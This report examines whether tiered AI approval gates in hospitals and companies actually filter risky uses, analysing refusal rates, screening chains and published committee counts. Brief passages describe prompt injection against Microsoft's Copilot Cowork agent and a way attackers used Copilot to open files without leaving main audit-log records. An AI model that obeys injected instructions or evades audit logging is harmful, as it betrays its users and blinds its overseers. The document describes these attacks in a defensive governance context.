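# Do tiered approval gates inside companies filter out risky AI uses?

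## What a tiered approval gate is and how to tell whether it filters

A tiered approval gate is a procedure that sorts an organization's proposed uses of AI by risk and requires somebody with authority to decide on the riskier ones before they go ahead. Banks, hospitals and technology companies run such gates under many names. Reviewers judge each use case, meaning a particular AI system used for a particular purpose by particular users, rather than the software alone, because the same language model can be harmless when it drafts meeting notes and dangerous when it drafts instructions for patients going home. AI labs face a similar decision about internal deployment, which means using a new model inside the company, often before its public release. For all these organizations, the question is whether the gate stops or fixes the uses that would do harm.

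The motives for building gates differ by industry. Banks check their models because a wrong one loses money. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, lists financial loss, errors in accounts and flawed decisions among the results. Banking also supplies some of the vocabulary. Model validation is a bank's check of whether a model works as intended and where it fails. Materiality is how much the model matters to the bank, judged by its purpose and the business that depends on it. Effective challenge is criticism by experts with the competence, independence and standing to force changes. Hospitals came under pressure from regulators. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox) describes how California's attorney general began writing to hospital chief executives in September 2022 for a list of the decision-making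 tools they used, which showed many of them that they needed an inventory. A federal rule of 2024 then required hospitals to make a "reasonable effort" to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. Microsoft's motive was embarrassment. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* traces the company's internal AI policies to the aftermath of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it posted abusive messages.

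### One tool's path through the gate

In an invented case, a hospital's discharge office wants a program that ranks patients going home by how badly they need a follow-up call from a nurse. The nurses can call only some of them, so the ranking determines who gets a call. Real tools come close to this. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model at a single hospital to predict which patients would be back within thirty days, and cautioned that a ranking does not by itself identify the patients whom a given intervention would help. The trial in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* found strong evidence that the calls work, so a patient whom the tool wrongly ranks low loses a real benefit.

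The invented tool has a fault that nobody in the discharge office knows about. Its vendor trained it to predict what each patient will cost, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found this fault in a widely used commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients. The health system spends less on Black patients because access to care is unequal, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

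Review begins with intake, the form or questionnaire a proposer uses to register a use case. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at one large US health system. On the intake form, a named leader provides the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the risks up to the worst case, any evidence on how the tool performs, and any approvals from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A tool that nobody registers bypasses the whole procedure. This happens with shadow AI, meaning AI that people in an organization use without its approval or knowledge. It also sometimes happens when a vendor adds AI features to software that a hospital already owns, which Parker and colleagues report that hospitals find hard to spot.

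The next step is screening, a quick first check that assigns the risk tier, which sets how much review a use case gets. Wells and colleagues use ten questions, and a single "yes" sends the tool on to further review. At least two of the questions should catch the ranking tool. One asks whether the tool's output could lead to decisions that differ between groups in an area with known disparities, such as access to care, and the other asks whether it supports decisions about treating or preventing disease. A third asks about insurance claims data, which a model that predicts cost is likely to use. The result depends heavily on who answers. In this health system, a data scientist does the screening. Elsewhere, the team that wants approval assigns its own tier, which is called self-classification, and a discharge office that sincerely thinks of its tool as a scheduling aid may answer "no" to every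 question. Screening matters because about half of the tools that Wells and colleagues had put through their process came out of it as low-risk.

Full review is the detailed examination that the higher tiers receive. In the FAIR-AI process, it also determines whether a tool counts as moderate or high risk. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether good evidence shows that benefits outweigh risks and whether the tool performs well in every key subgroup of patients. An answer of "uncertain" on questions like these puts the tool in the high tier. For the ranking tool, the useful question is what the model predicts. A reviewer who asks this and then compares scores with actual illness across racial groups will find the fault. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* points out that cost is an effective stand-in for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a reviewer who looks only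 at overall accuracy may well pass the tool.

Someone then decides whether the project may proceed. Strictly speaking, an approval gate is a point that a project may not pass without a recorded decision. Some hospital committees only issue a recommendation and leave the decision to an executive or budget holder, so they do not run a gate in this sense. Where there is a real gate, there are five possible outcomes for the ranking tool.

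- The committee approves it as proposed.
- The committee grants conditional approval, which is permission to proceed if the office adopts stated changes or limits. Here it might demand that the vendor retrain the model to predict illness, and confine the tool to one ward until then. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) gives this outcome a numerical form. Business and risk staff fix two thresholds for each measure before they see any results, and a tool that scores between the two may launch with extra checks or a narrower scope, plus a dated commitment to reach the upper one.
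- The committee sends the proposal back for more evidence or a trial. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* offers only "endorse" and "defer" as final decisions, and lets the committee run a new model in the background for six months before it considers clinical use.
- The office withdraws the proposal, perhaps because it can see what is coming.
- The committee refuses.

One submission can also have more than one outcome. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a case in which reviewers declined to support face recognition at traffic stops, and the police customer dropped the idea. But the reviewers allowed a trial inside prisons, with safeguards.

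If the tool goes live, monitoring begins. Wells and colleagues have the responsible leader regularly attest that the use still matches the approved one, that data and workflows have not substantially changed, that the tool is delivering the expected benefits, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have emerged. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents that organizations build for themselves, lists events that should trigger a fresh assessment, such as a new integration or wider access to data. Suppose the hospital later uses the same ranking to choose who gets home visits. The software is unchanged, but the new purpose makes this a new use case, so it should go back to intake.

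### Why a refusal rate does not measure filtering

Outsiders judging a gate usually ask about its refusal rate, the share of submitted use cases that reviewers turn down. The alteration rate is the share that change because of the review. Neither rate includes misses, which are harmful use cases that go live without anyone stopping or fixing them.

In an example with invented numbers, a gate receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 would do serious harm as proposed. Screening sends 40 of those 50 to full review, along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Full review stops or repairs 30 of the 40 harmful proposals and mistakenly stops 19 of the 95 harmless ones.

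| Invented figures | Proposals | Reach full review | Gate stops or repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful as proposed | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless | 950 | 95 | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | 135 | 49 |

The gate acted on 49 of the 1,000 proposals (4.9%) and let the other 95% through untouched. Those 49 included 30 of the 50 harmful proposals, or 60%. A lottery that stopped 49 proposals at random would also act on 4.9%, but since one proposal in twenty is harmful, it would catch only two or three harmful ones on average (49 × 0.05 = 2.45). The share of all proposals acted on therefore can't show whether a gate filters better than a lottery.

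The refusal rate alone can mislead even more. If the reviewers repaired all 30 of the harmful proposals they caught and refused only the 19 harmless ones, the refusal rate would be 1.9% and every refusal would be a mistake. A gate that rejected 300 of the 1,000 for incomplete paperwork, regardless of harm, would have a refusal rate of 30% but catch only about 15 of the 50 harmful proposals, half as many as the gate that acted on 49. The refusal rate also depends on the quality of the proposals submitted. A working gate therefore lowers its own refusal rate as proposers learn what reviewers object to and fix it before submitting.

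Research ethics boards, which must approve most studies on people before they start, have faced this problem for decades, and their records show how much the choice of measure matters. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports on 377 proposals from 2013 through 2015. The board rejected only 32 of them (about 8%), but of the 302 studies it approved after deliberation, it required changes to 134 (44%) before approving them. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, a self-assessment by a Thai university's committee, gives a refusal rate of 2% for clinical studies, but this excludes 13 studies that the researchers withdrew or that the committee dropped after a long silence, some of which may effectively have been refusals.

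Nobody has established what share of proposals a gate should approve. Committees that review animal experiments in Sweden approved the great majority of applications, 18.1% of them only after changes. According to *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, some commentators read high approval as proof that such committees work badly, while others reply that no standard exists for what proportion they should reject. The second group is right to object, because a high approval rate can't show whether a gate works unless we know how many proposals were harmful to begin with.

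The alteration rate is a better measure than the refusal rate because it counts repairs, but it doesn't show whether the changes addressed the danger. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarizes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews at 10 large US medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But in studies that carried more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to minimize that risk, and half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. An AI committee could match that 88% by rewording user notices without ever asking what the ranking tool predicts.

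### The chain behind the result

What an organization needs to know is the share of harmful uses that its gate filters out. That share is the product of four others:

share filtered = share submitted × share sent to full review × share of faults found × share of decisions that hold

Each share covers only the harmful uses that passed the previous step. The second is the fraction of submitted harmful uses that screening sends on. The last is the fraction of detected faults where the refusal or required change takes effect, meaning that no executive overrules it and the team does not skip the condition. Because each share is conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent.

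With invented values of 0.8, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9, teams submit 80 of 100 harmful uses, screening sends 64 of those to full review, reviewers find the fault in 48, and about 43 of the resulting decisions hold. The gate filters out about 43% of harmful uses, although no step looks bad on its own. The two middle values come from the earlier example (40 of 50, then 30 of 40), which gave 60% because it counted only the proposals that reached the gate and assumed that every decision held.

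The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so the weakest step limits how much improving the others can help. Reviewers who found every fault in the uses they saw would raise the 43% only to about 58%, since 36 of the 100 harmful uses never reach them. A gate with a submission rate of 30% and three flawless steps filters 30% of harmful uses. The formula gives every harmful use equal weight. If the uses it misses are the most damaging ones, a gate that filters 43% of harmful uses prevents much less than 43% of the harm.

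Real values are hard to fill in because, outside an invented example, nobody has a list of the harmful 50. Ethics boards, though long established, also lack such a list. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the two agencies that oversee about 2,300 boards. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither agency had assessed how well the reviews protect people, partly because no validated measures exist. The health department's advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), recommended more inspections, accreditation and training, but conceded that these are proxies for effectiveness.

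GAO's suggestions included mock protocols, which are proposals submitted with a known fault to see what happens. It had already tried this for *Human Subjects Research* (2009), when its investigators set up fictitious companies, used counterfeit documents and invented a medical device. One of the three boards they approached approved the study. Three boards are too few to yield a rate, but the approval is a directly observed miss, which refusal statistics could not have revealed. A company could plant a version of the call-ranking tool in its own intake queue and learn something about screening and full review within weeks. This would not test the first link, registration, because someone deliberately fills in the form for a planted case. To estimate how often registration fails, an organization has to look for AI that nobody registered, as some of the hospitals that Parker and colleagues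 spoke to do through their IT and purchasing offices.

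## Three views of what the gates achieve

Nobody has a list of the harmful uses that gates miss, so people judge gates mostly by what they can see. Hospital executives and company review offices see projects that improved or went away, and they tend to believe that gates filter out risky uses. Researchers who interview ethics and privacy staff often hear about reviewers with little power, and many of these researchers suspect that gates are largely ceremonial. Other critics argue that a single approval before launch can't be the main control over systems that keep changing afterwards. Microsoft partly shares the first and third views, since it defends its pre-launch reviews but says they are no longer enough.

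### The case that gates filter

Daniel Barchi, chief information officer of the hospital chain CommonSpirit Health, makes the simplest argument for the gates. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*, he says that the chain's AI committee has turned down a number of proposals, which "proves that it's a viable and good safety system." The rejections show that the committee is able to refuse proposals, but not that it refuses the risky ones, since choosing at random would also produce rejections.

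*Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a panel at which Barchi spoke, gives an example. CommonSpirit was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe, a program that listens to appointments and drafts the clinical notes. The vendor could not meet the chain's requirements on the use of patient data, so the committee dropped it. A committee that existed only for show would probably have found a way to keep an existing vendor. But other companies sell scribes, so dropping this one was less of a loss to the business than giving up scribes altogether would have been.

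Defenders of gates put more weight on the projects that reviewers change. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two. One is Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for its user. Reviewers and the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own products to find weaknesses, identified prompt injection as a key risk. An outsider can hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent may obey them. Cowork now asks before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. It also refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees.

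The other product, Copilot Health, answers medical questions. Its reviewers worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The product team designed the system to ask follow-up questions and draw on credible medical sources. Both products would appear only as approvals in a count of refusals.

However, Microsoft chose these examples, and neither account shows what the team would have done without the reviewers. A team building a health chatbot has its own reasons to make it ask follow-up questions.

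*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a study better known for its criticism of the industry, offers some independent support for the gates. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. A few described mandatory impact assessments at the start of development, with committee approval required for any use marked as sensitive. They mostly liked the arrangement, and one said that it would "catch things that might have otherwise gone through the net." Interviewees also said that advice given while a product was still an idea could change its direction. These impressions come from a small minority of the sample, but those interviewees had little reason to flatter their employers.

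The filter view also relies on deterrence, in which people abandon or repair harmful projects because they expect a review. If everyone knows that a company bans some kind of use, few teams will spend months preparing one. Microsoft, for example, bans any use in its "restricted" categories for AI applications that it obtains from other companies.

If people abandon or repair a share *d* of harmful ideas in advance, and the gate filters out a share *f* of the rest, then the total share prevented is

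*d* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

If *f* is the invented 43% from the previous section and *d* is 40%, also invented, the gate prevents about 66% of harmful uses. Most of that benefit does not appear in the committee's records. The calculation overstates the benefit, though, because deterrence probably works best on obviously bad ideas. The remaining harmful proposals would then be harder to spot, and *f* would fall. A gate may also deter good ideas.

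A bigger problem with the deterrence explanation is that it fits almost any record. A committee that receives no dangerous proposals may have discouraged them, or teams may be going ahead without telling it. The committee's records would look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, a company could look for unregistered AI uses and ask teams which ideas they dropped and why.

### The case that gates are ceremony

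Skeptics point out that the team seeking approval supplies the facts about its own tool and chooses the words that describe it. Its managers have a launch date to meet and often have more power than the reviewers. The team could also misdescribe the tool without being dishonest, like the hypothetical discharge office that mistook its patient-ranking tool for a scheduling aid.

Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organization's formal procedures and what actually happens. Sometimes staff ignore the procedure, and sometimes they follow it faithfully but it does little to serve its intended purpose. Ali and colleagues argue that AI ethics is especially prone to this second, subtler kind, which tends to arise where results are hard to measure. The results of approval gates are also hard to measure.

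Interviewees said that product managers controlled the time and money needed for ethics evaluations and resisted advice that would delay a launch. A former ethics worker said that in such conflicts, sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team." Product teams often came to the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before release, when major changes were hardest to make. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing. Another interviewee left the company where he had started the ethics work, partly because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they turned against him.

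The researchers also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems there "rarely surface." Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

This evidence is vivid but limited. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. More importantly, most interviewees described companies that had no formal review process. They were trying to persuade colleagues they had no authority to stop, so the study is better evidence about companies without gates than about how gates perform. It is relevant to gates mainly because a committee's members have to deal with the same product managers and launch dates.

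*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) explains how even a legally required procedure can become a formality. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software. By his account, vague laws leave a company's own staff to decide what compliance means. Some define it as protecting the company from fines and lawsuits, and they create training courses, audits and records for that purpose. Judges and regulators may then accept the records as evidence that the company protects people. Privacy impact assessments, for example, are supposed to identify threats to individuals, but a company concerned about its own liability can use them as a paper trail. One corporate lawyer told Waldman that many of the programs he had seen were "more based on organizational risks."

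For the patient-ranking tool, a reviewer who thinks this way asks whether the hospital might be sued, while one concerned with patients asks who will miss a call. The two questions often lead to the same decision. But a patient who never gets a call is unlikely to know that an algorithm was responsible, so is unlikely to sue.

Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals push hard for consumers, and that the threat of a large fine can get executives' attention. In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, the blog's author views privacy programs more favorably, calling them "generally a good thing," but agrees that they have significant shortcomings. Waldman's research shows how a compliance program can lose its purpose, but it doesn't measure what proportion of programs do.

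More recent research has looked at how people fill in the forms. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organization in 2023. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI.) Its governance staff provided templates, training and personal coaching, but a data scientist filling in a design template still skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its risk assessments afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organization made her, so they did not work as a true gate. The researchers also caution against generalizing from one organization.

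The same researchers then gave 29 practitioners a tool modeled on Microsoft's impact assessment form and showed some of them short, surprising stories about harms that their own systems might cause. Those participants spent ten times as long identifying harms as people who saw ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This complicates the skeptics' case because it suggests that part of the problem is how forms prompt people, which a company can fix without changing who has power. The experiment did not test whether people would disclose a harm when doing so might delay their own launch.

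*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025, suggests that these problems extend beyond a few companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other development, and staff in several feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises. In *PrivacyMotiv* (2025), none of the sixteen designers studied had ever conducted a privacy review, and the few who mentioned a legal or ethics department said that it played little part in routine design reviews.

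But Deng and colleagues also found progress. Newer studies describe oversight boards, mandatory checklists and risk thresholds that products must meet before deployment. An optimist can take this as a sign that the old complaints are becoming outdated, while a skeptic can reply that decoupling would also produce more procedure. The literature can't settle the matter, because 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. As a result, there is much more evidence about what it's like to do this work than about whether harmful products got through.

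### The case against relying on one approval

A committee approves a system as it stands on a particular day, but the vendor may later update the model, or staff may find a new use for it. AI agents make this problem worse, because their risk depends on which tools and data they can access, what they remember and how they combine their actions. An agent that was harmless when it could only read calendars may become dangerous when someone connects it to the payment system.

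Microsoft's report describes a shift "from release and point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance." A companion post, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), argues that organizations must be able to see what their systems are doing, test them and intervene, "not just assess them before deployment." In practice, this means giving each agent an identity and limited permissions, recording its actions, and blocking forbidden ones while it runs. Some of these controls are themselves small approval gates. For example, when Cowork asks a user to confirm an email, the user approves one action instead of the whole product.

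Hospitals offer examples of both the problem and a possible response. At Intermountain Health, a program that summarizes medical records turned a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient." A committee reading a proposal could easily miss this kind of error, although testing on enough real notes might have exposed it. WellSpan Health approves its AI agent for patient phone calls in stages, based on how the agent has performed. According to AHA, a person reviews every interaction before the hospital system lets the agent act more independently.

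Monitoring usually detects harm after it has begun, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. Someone also has to decide what to look for. The patient-ranking tool would produce no error message, so a hospital that never compared the tool's scores with patients' later illness would miss the fault in monitoring, as it had in review.

The monitoring system may also fail. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the main audit log. A separate logging system had captured the activity, and Microsoft searched more than 90 million of its entries and found no evidence that anyone had harmed customers this way.

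Critics of pre-launch approval also complain that slow gates drive staff to unapproved tools. An employee who expects to wait months for a decision can open a public chatbot today. Intermountain's leaders aim to get from an idea to a decision within 30 days, but that doesn't show that delay leads staff to use unapproved tools. If it does, a stricter, slower review could filter out fewer harmful uses. In the previous section's invented example, raising the share of faults found from 75% to 90% would increase the share of harmful uses filtered out from 43% to 52%. If the extra delay also cut the share of harmful uses that staff submit from 80% to 60%, only 39% would be filtered out.

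One compromise is to keep the gate but reassess a use when something important changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* lists events that trigger a new assessment. Somebody still has to notice the event and report it.

### What would show who is right

A low refusal rate fits all three views, so it isn't evidence for any one over the others. The views differ on what kinds of changes reviewers obtain and what happens when a decision is expensive for the business.

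| Question | If gates filter | If gates are ceremony | If one approval is the wrong main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do gates refuse or change projects? | Few refusals, but many changes that remove a danger | Few refusals, with changes mostly to wording and paperwork | Perhaps many useful changes, but later updates undo or bypass some of them |
| Do risky uses reach full review? | Most do | Many don't, because teams describe them as low-risk | The original use may, but new uses and added capabilities often don't |
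| Does review find the faults? | Usually | Seldom, because reviewers depend on the proposer's account | It finds those visible before launch and misses those that emerge in use |
| Do its decisions hold? | Yes, even when the business wants to launch | Mainly when they cost the business little | For a while, unless someone keeps checking |

The views also differ on whether the record of hospitals, companies and banks applies to AI labs deciding whether to deploy models internally. People who think gates filter out risky uses would expect the lessons to carry over, as long as a lab gives its reviewers similar authority. Skeptics would expect labs to do worse, because the people who approve a new model may also want it for their own work. Critics of one-time approval would expect permissions, logs and the ability to cut off access to matter more than the initial approval, because a lab can keep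 changing the model and connecting it to new tools after staff start using it.

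## How often hospital committees refuse or change AI tools

Few hospitals publish how many AI tools their committees have refused, and counts of the tools they changed are even harder to find. The available figures suggest that outright refusals are uncommon. The largest hospital chain with a published count refused perhaps one proposal in fifteen. Committees that explain their refusals cite cost and usefulness at least as often as danger to patients.

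### How two hospital gates reach a decision

Many tools never go before a committee in Wells and colleagues' FAIR-AI process. The ten-question checklist clears about half of all tools as low-risk, meaning any harm should be minor and easy for users to notice. For the rest, a data scientist and the leader who wants the tool answer up to sixteen more questions and imagine the worst that could happen, calling in other experts as needed.

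A tool is moderate-risk if it could do more than minor harm but the surrounding workflow limits that harm, for instance because a person reviews every output. It is high-risk if the harm could be serious, if an ethical or legal problem remains unsolved, or if there is too little evidence to recommend going ahead. One bad answer puts a tool in the high tier. Wells and colleagues rejected a combined score because it could dilute a single serious problem. The discussion can move a tool to a lower tier, because understanding the tool better sometimes changes an answer on the original checklist.

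Only high-risk tools go to the AI governance committee, which has three options. It can let the tool proceed under the conditions for high-risk tools, which include a label explaining the tool to its users and regular training for them. It can limit the tool to a pilot or a research study. Or it can refuse the tool if the risk to the organization would be intolerable.

Wells and colleagues don't report how many tools had each outcome. They say that many lacked the evidence to support their use and needed research or a pilot first, so the middle option may well be common. Refusal rates are also ambiguous under this design because they depend on which proposals are counted. If a hospital received 100 proposals, sent 20 to its committee and refused five, its refusal rate would be 5% of all proposals or 25% of those the committee reviewed. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules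 CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*, the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland says that some uses there will be "auto-approved" when they carry no material risk. Including those in the total would lower the overall refusal rate even if the committee were no more lenient.

Stanford Health Care does much more work on each tool. Its process is called FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable" models, and Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe three stages. The first stage examines whether the tool is worth having, and it has four parts:

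- The team maps the workflow, marking each point where the tool's output would trigger an action, and looks for existing alternatives.
- It simulates that workflow to estimate how much good the tool could do with the staff available. A program that correctly flags 50 patients a day helps few of them if the clinic can see only ten.
- It projects the costs of buying or building the tool, maintaining it, staffing it and providing the care that follows, and compares them with the costs of carrying on as before.
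- Ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives to find points where their values conflict.

The Stanford lab that conducts the ethics interviews now speaks to eight to ten people about each tool and aims to finish within 30 days, according to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. It also helps proposers make the best case they can for their tool. Some fixes therefore happen before any decision, and a count of conditional approvals would not include them.

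The second stage covers practical questions, such as which computers will run the model and who will pay for it. The third produces a plan for testing and monitoring. The tool first runs on real patients' data without staff seeing its output. Staff then begin to act on the output, sometimes only for randomly selected patients so that the hospital can measure the effect. The monitoring plan sets out how often to check whether the model is accurate, whether staff use it as intended, and how patients fare. It also sets out when to retrain or retire the model. A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the reports at a monthly meeting and recommends which tools should advance.

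### What became of Stanford's six tools

Callahan and colleagues report on the first six tools to complete the first stage. Two of them moved into implementation.

| What the tool does | Patients a year | Projected finances | Example of an ethical concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds patients with narrowed leg arteries | about 1,400 | Sustainable | Meant to reduce missed cases among women and nonwhite patients, but would mostly reach white patients | Advanced |
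| Improves inpatient records and billing codes | about 35,000 | Sustainable | Could raise patients' own bills | Advanced |
| Estimates calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | about 5,800 | Sustainable | Unclear who would act on the scores | Did not advance, no reason given |
| Predicts which cancer patients will need emergency care | about 700 | Needs outside support | May favor patients who already seek care | Did not advance because of nursing costs |
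| Screens emergency patients for a severe type of heart attack | about 150 | Needs outside support | Other patients might have less access to heart tracings | Did not advance because it would reach few patients for its cost |
| Detects sepsis acquired in the hospital | about 2,700 | Needs outside support | No testing yet in a clinical setting | Did not advance because missed cases would be too costly |

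The committee was deciding where to spend limited money and staff time, so this result does not amount to a 67% refusal rate. The data science team could complete about one assessment a month and hoped to deploy three to five projects a year. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single model costs more than $200,000. When the team recommends against a tool, it also discusses what changes might reverse the recommendation, so a stalled tool may come back.

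The tool for cancer patients closely resembles the invented program that ranks patients for follow-up calls. Nurses would contact the patients it selected, in the hope of sparing them an emergency visit. The ethics reviewers also found a similar fault. The developers had trained the model on patients who came to the emergency department, so it might direct help toward people who readily seek care and away from those who don't. Finding this fault was a real success for the review, but the stated reason for not advancing the tool was that full-time nurses would cost too much for so few patients. Callahan and colleagues add that including more types of cancer would change this. We don't know whether the fault alone would have stopped the tool.

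The billing tool had an ethical problem too, but its finances were sound and it advanced. Callahan and colleagues explain that leaders favored projects whose ethical problems they could monitor or could fix by changing the workflow. They don't say what, if anything, Stanford changed to protect patients from higher bills.

### The published counts

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) gives an early count from UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system: ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications. Deployments can outnumber applications because replacing a model with a better version counts as another deployment. The retirements were not failures. One model, which predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor,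 became unnecessary once the hospital raised its regular staffing.

The only outcome that resembles a refusal involved a tool that performed too poorly for clinical care and never fully went live. Counting it as a refusal alongside ten deployments gives a refusal rate of 9%, but with so few decisions the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%. Tools that predated the committee went through a shortened process, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may have missed AI embedded in broader products. The count also predates ChatGPT, and the listed applications are mostly prediction models rather than scribes or chatbots.

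CommonSpirit's figures are larger and more recent. Wicklund (2025), in *What's Holding AI Back?*, reported 15 refusals and about 200 tools in use in October 2025. By July 2026, according to AHA, there were 17 refusals and 260 active tools. If each active tool represents one approval, the refusal rates are:

October 2025: 15 ÷ (15 + 200) ≈ 7.0%

July 2026: 17 ÷ (17 + 260) ≈ 6.1%

In the roughly nine months between the two dates, the chain gained some 60 active tools and refused only two proposals, which implies a refusal rate of about 3% for that period. The committee meets every two weeks, so it refused nothing at roughly nine in ten meetings. Proposers may have learned what the committee objects to, or the committee may have become more lenient, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

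These percentages are rough because they compare refused use cases with active tools, and one tool may have several uses. If each active tool had two approved use cases, the 2026 rate would fall to about 3%.

Some tools may also have been in use before the committee existed. CommonSpirit's Daniel Barchi told Becker's Hospital Review that the chain had about 160 AI applications two years before it reached 230. If the committee never ruled on those 160, the 2026 rate would rise to about 15% (17 of 117). A correction that large is unlikely, because Wicklund writes that the 200 tools had "made it through review." But reviewing a tool that staff already rely on is different from deciding whether to start using it.

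The data also omit withdrawn proposals. If sponsors withdrew as many proposals as the committee refused, about 12% would never have gone ahead. Counting tools that the committee approved but the chain later dropped would lower the refusal rate.

CommonSpirit's committee rejected one AI scribe vendor over patient data but did not reject the idea of an AI scribe, so it isn't clear whether this decision is one of the 17 refused use cases.

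Other hospital systems publish how many tools they use but not how many they refuse.

| Hospital system | Date | AI in use | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health | 2022 | 10 deployments, 9 applications | 1 |
| Duke Health | 2022 | 52 models under oversight | Not published |
| CommonSpirit | October 2025 | about 200 tools | 15 |
| CommonSpirit | July 2026 | 260 tools | 17 |
| Montefiore | 2026 | more than 80 tools | Some, number not published |
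| WellSpan | July 2026 | 21 tools | Not published |

Duke doesn't report refusals, which is disappointing because its review program, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, is unusually well documented. Under Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. Duke Health evaluates the tools at checkpoints from development or purchase through to monitoring. The committee can also attach conditions. According to a note in Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024), it may require a research protocol approved by an ethics board before a tool is used clinically. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) lists 52 models in the program's portfolio, but that figure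 doesn't show how many others dropped out.

Two of Duke's leaders describe its standards differently. In *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance* (Wicklund, 2025), Eric Poon, the chief health information officer, says that "we don't ask for a mountain of evidence up front" and that Duke needs to fail often and fast. In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* (Hujber), Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs ABCDS, says her team does not move forward with a tool if its value is unclear or it creates more risk than benefit. Both could be right if Duke lets unproven tools start and stops the weak ones at a later checkpoint. Many of the tools it filters out would then be abandoned projects that nobody records as refusals.

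### Changes and delays

One example of a change comes from North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont. Batchelder and Dale (2026), in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, explain that its AI committee can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, so it cannot recommend outright refusal. In early 2025, when the hospital was considering an AI scribe, physicians asked whether patients had to consent. The hospital's ethics committee recommended that they should. The new AI committee then decided what form the consent should take and made sure patients could opt out or use an alternative when needed.

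Batchelder and Dale are not neutral, because Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article and Dale co-chairs the committee. They also don't report how many approvals were conditional. Still, the change was substantive because the vendor's servers would hold patient recordings outside the hospital's direct control, and a count of refusals would leave it out.

Refusal counts also leave out delay. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) draws on a survey and on interviews with leaders from more than 20 US health systems. New proposals outpaced committee decisions by nearly three to two. Most systems received four to six proposals a month, but half of them finalized fewer than three decisions. More than three-quarters had the equivalent of two or fewer full-time staff running the program. Elion helps hospitals vet technology, so it stands to gain commercially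 if they are short of reviewers, but the backlog is plausible.

A hospital that received five proposals a month and decided two for every three it received would receive 60 in a year and decide 40. If it refused 6% of those 40, it would refuse two or three, while 20 proposals would still be waiting. Delay would hold back about eight times as many tools as refusal. But delay would not affect dangerous tools more than others unless reviewers deliberately left the dangerous ones until last.

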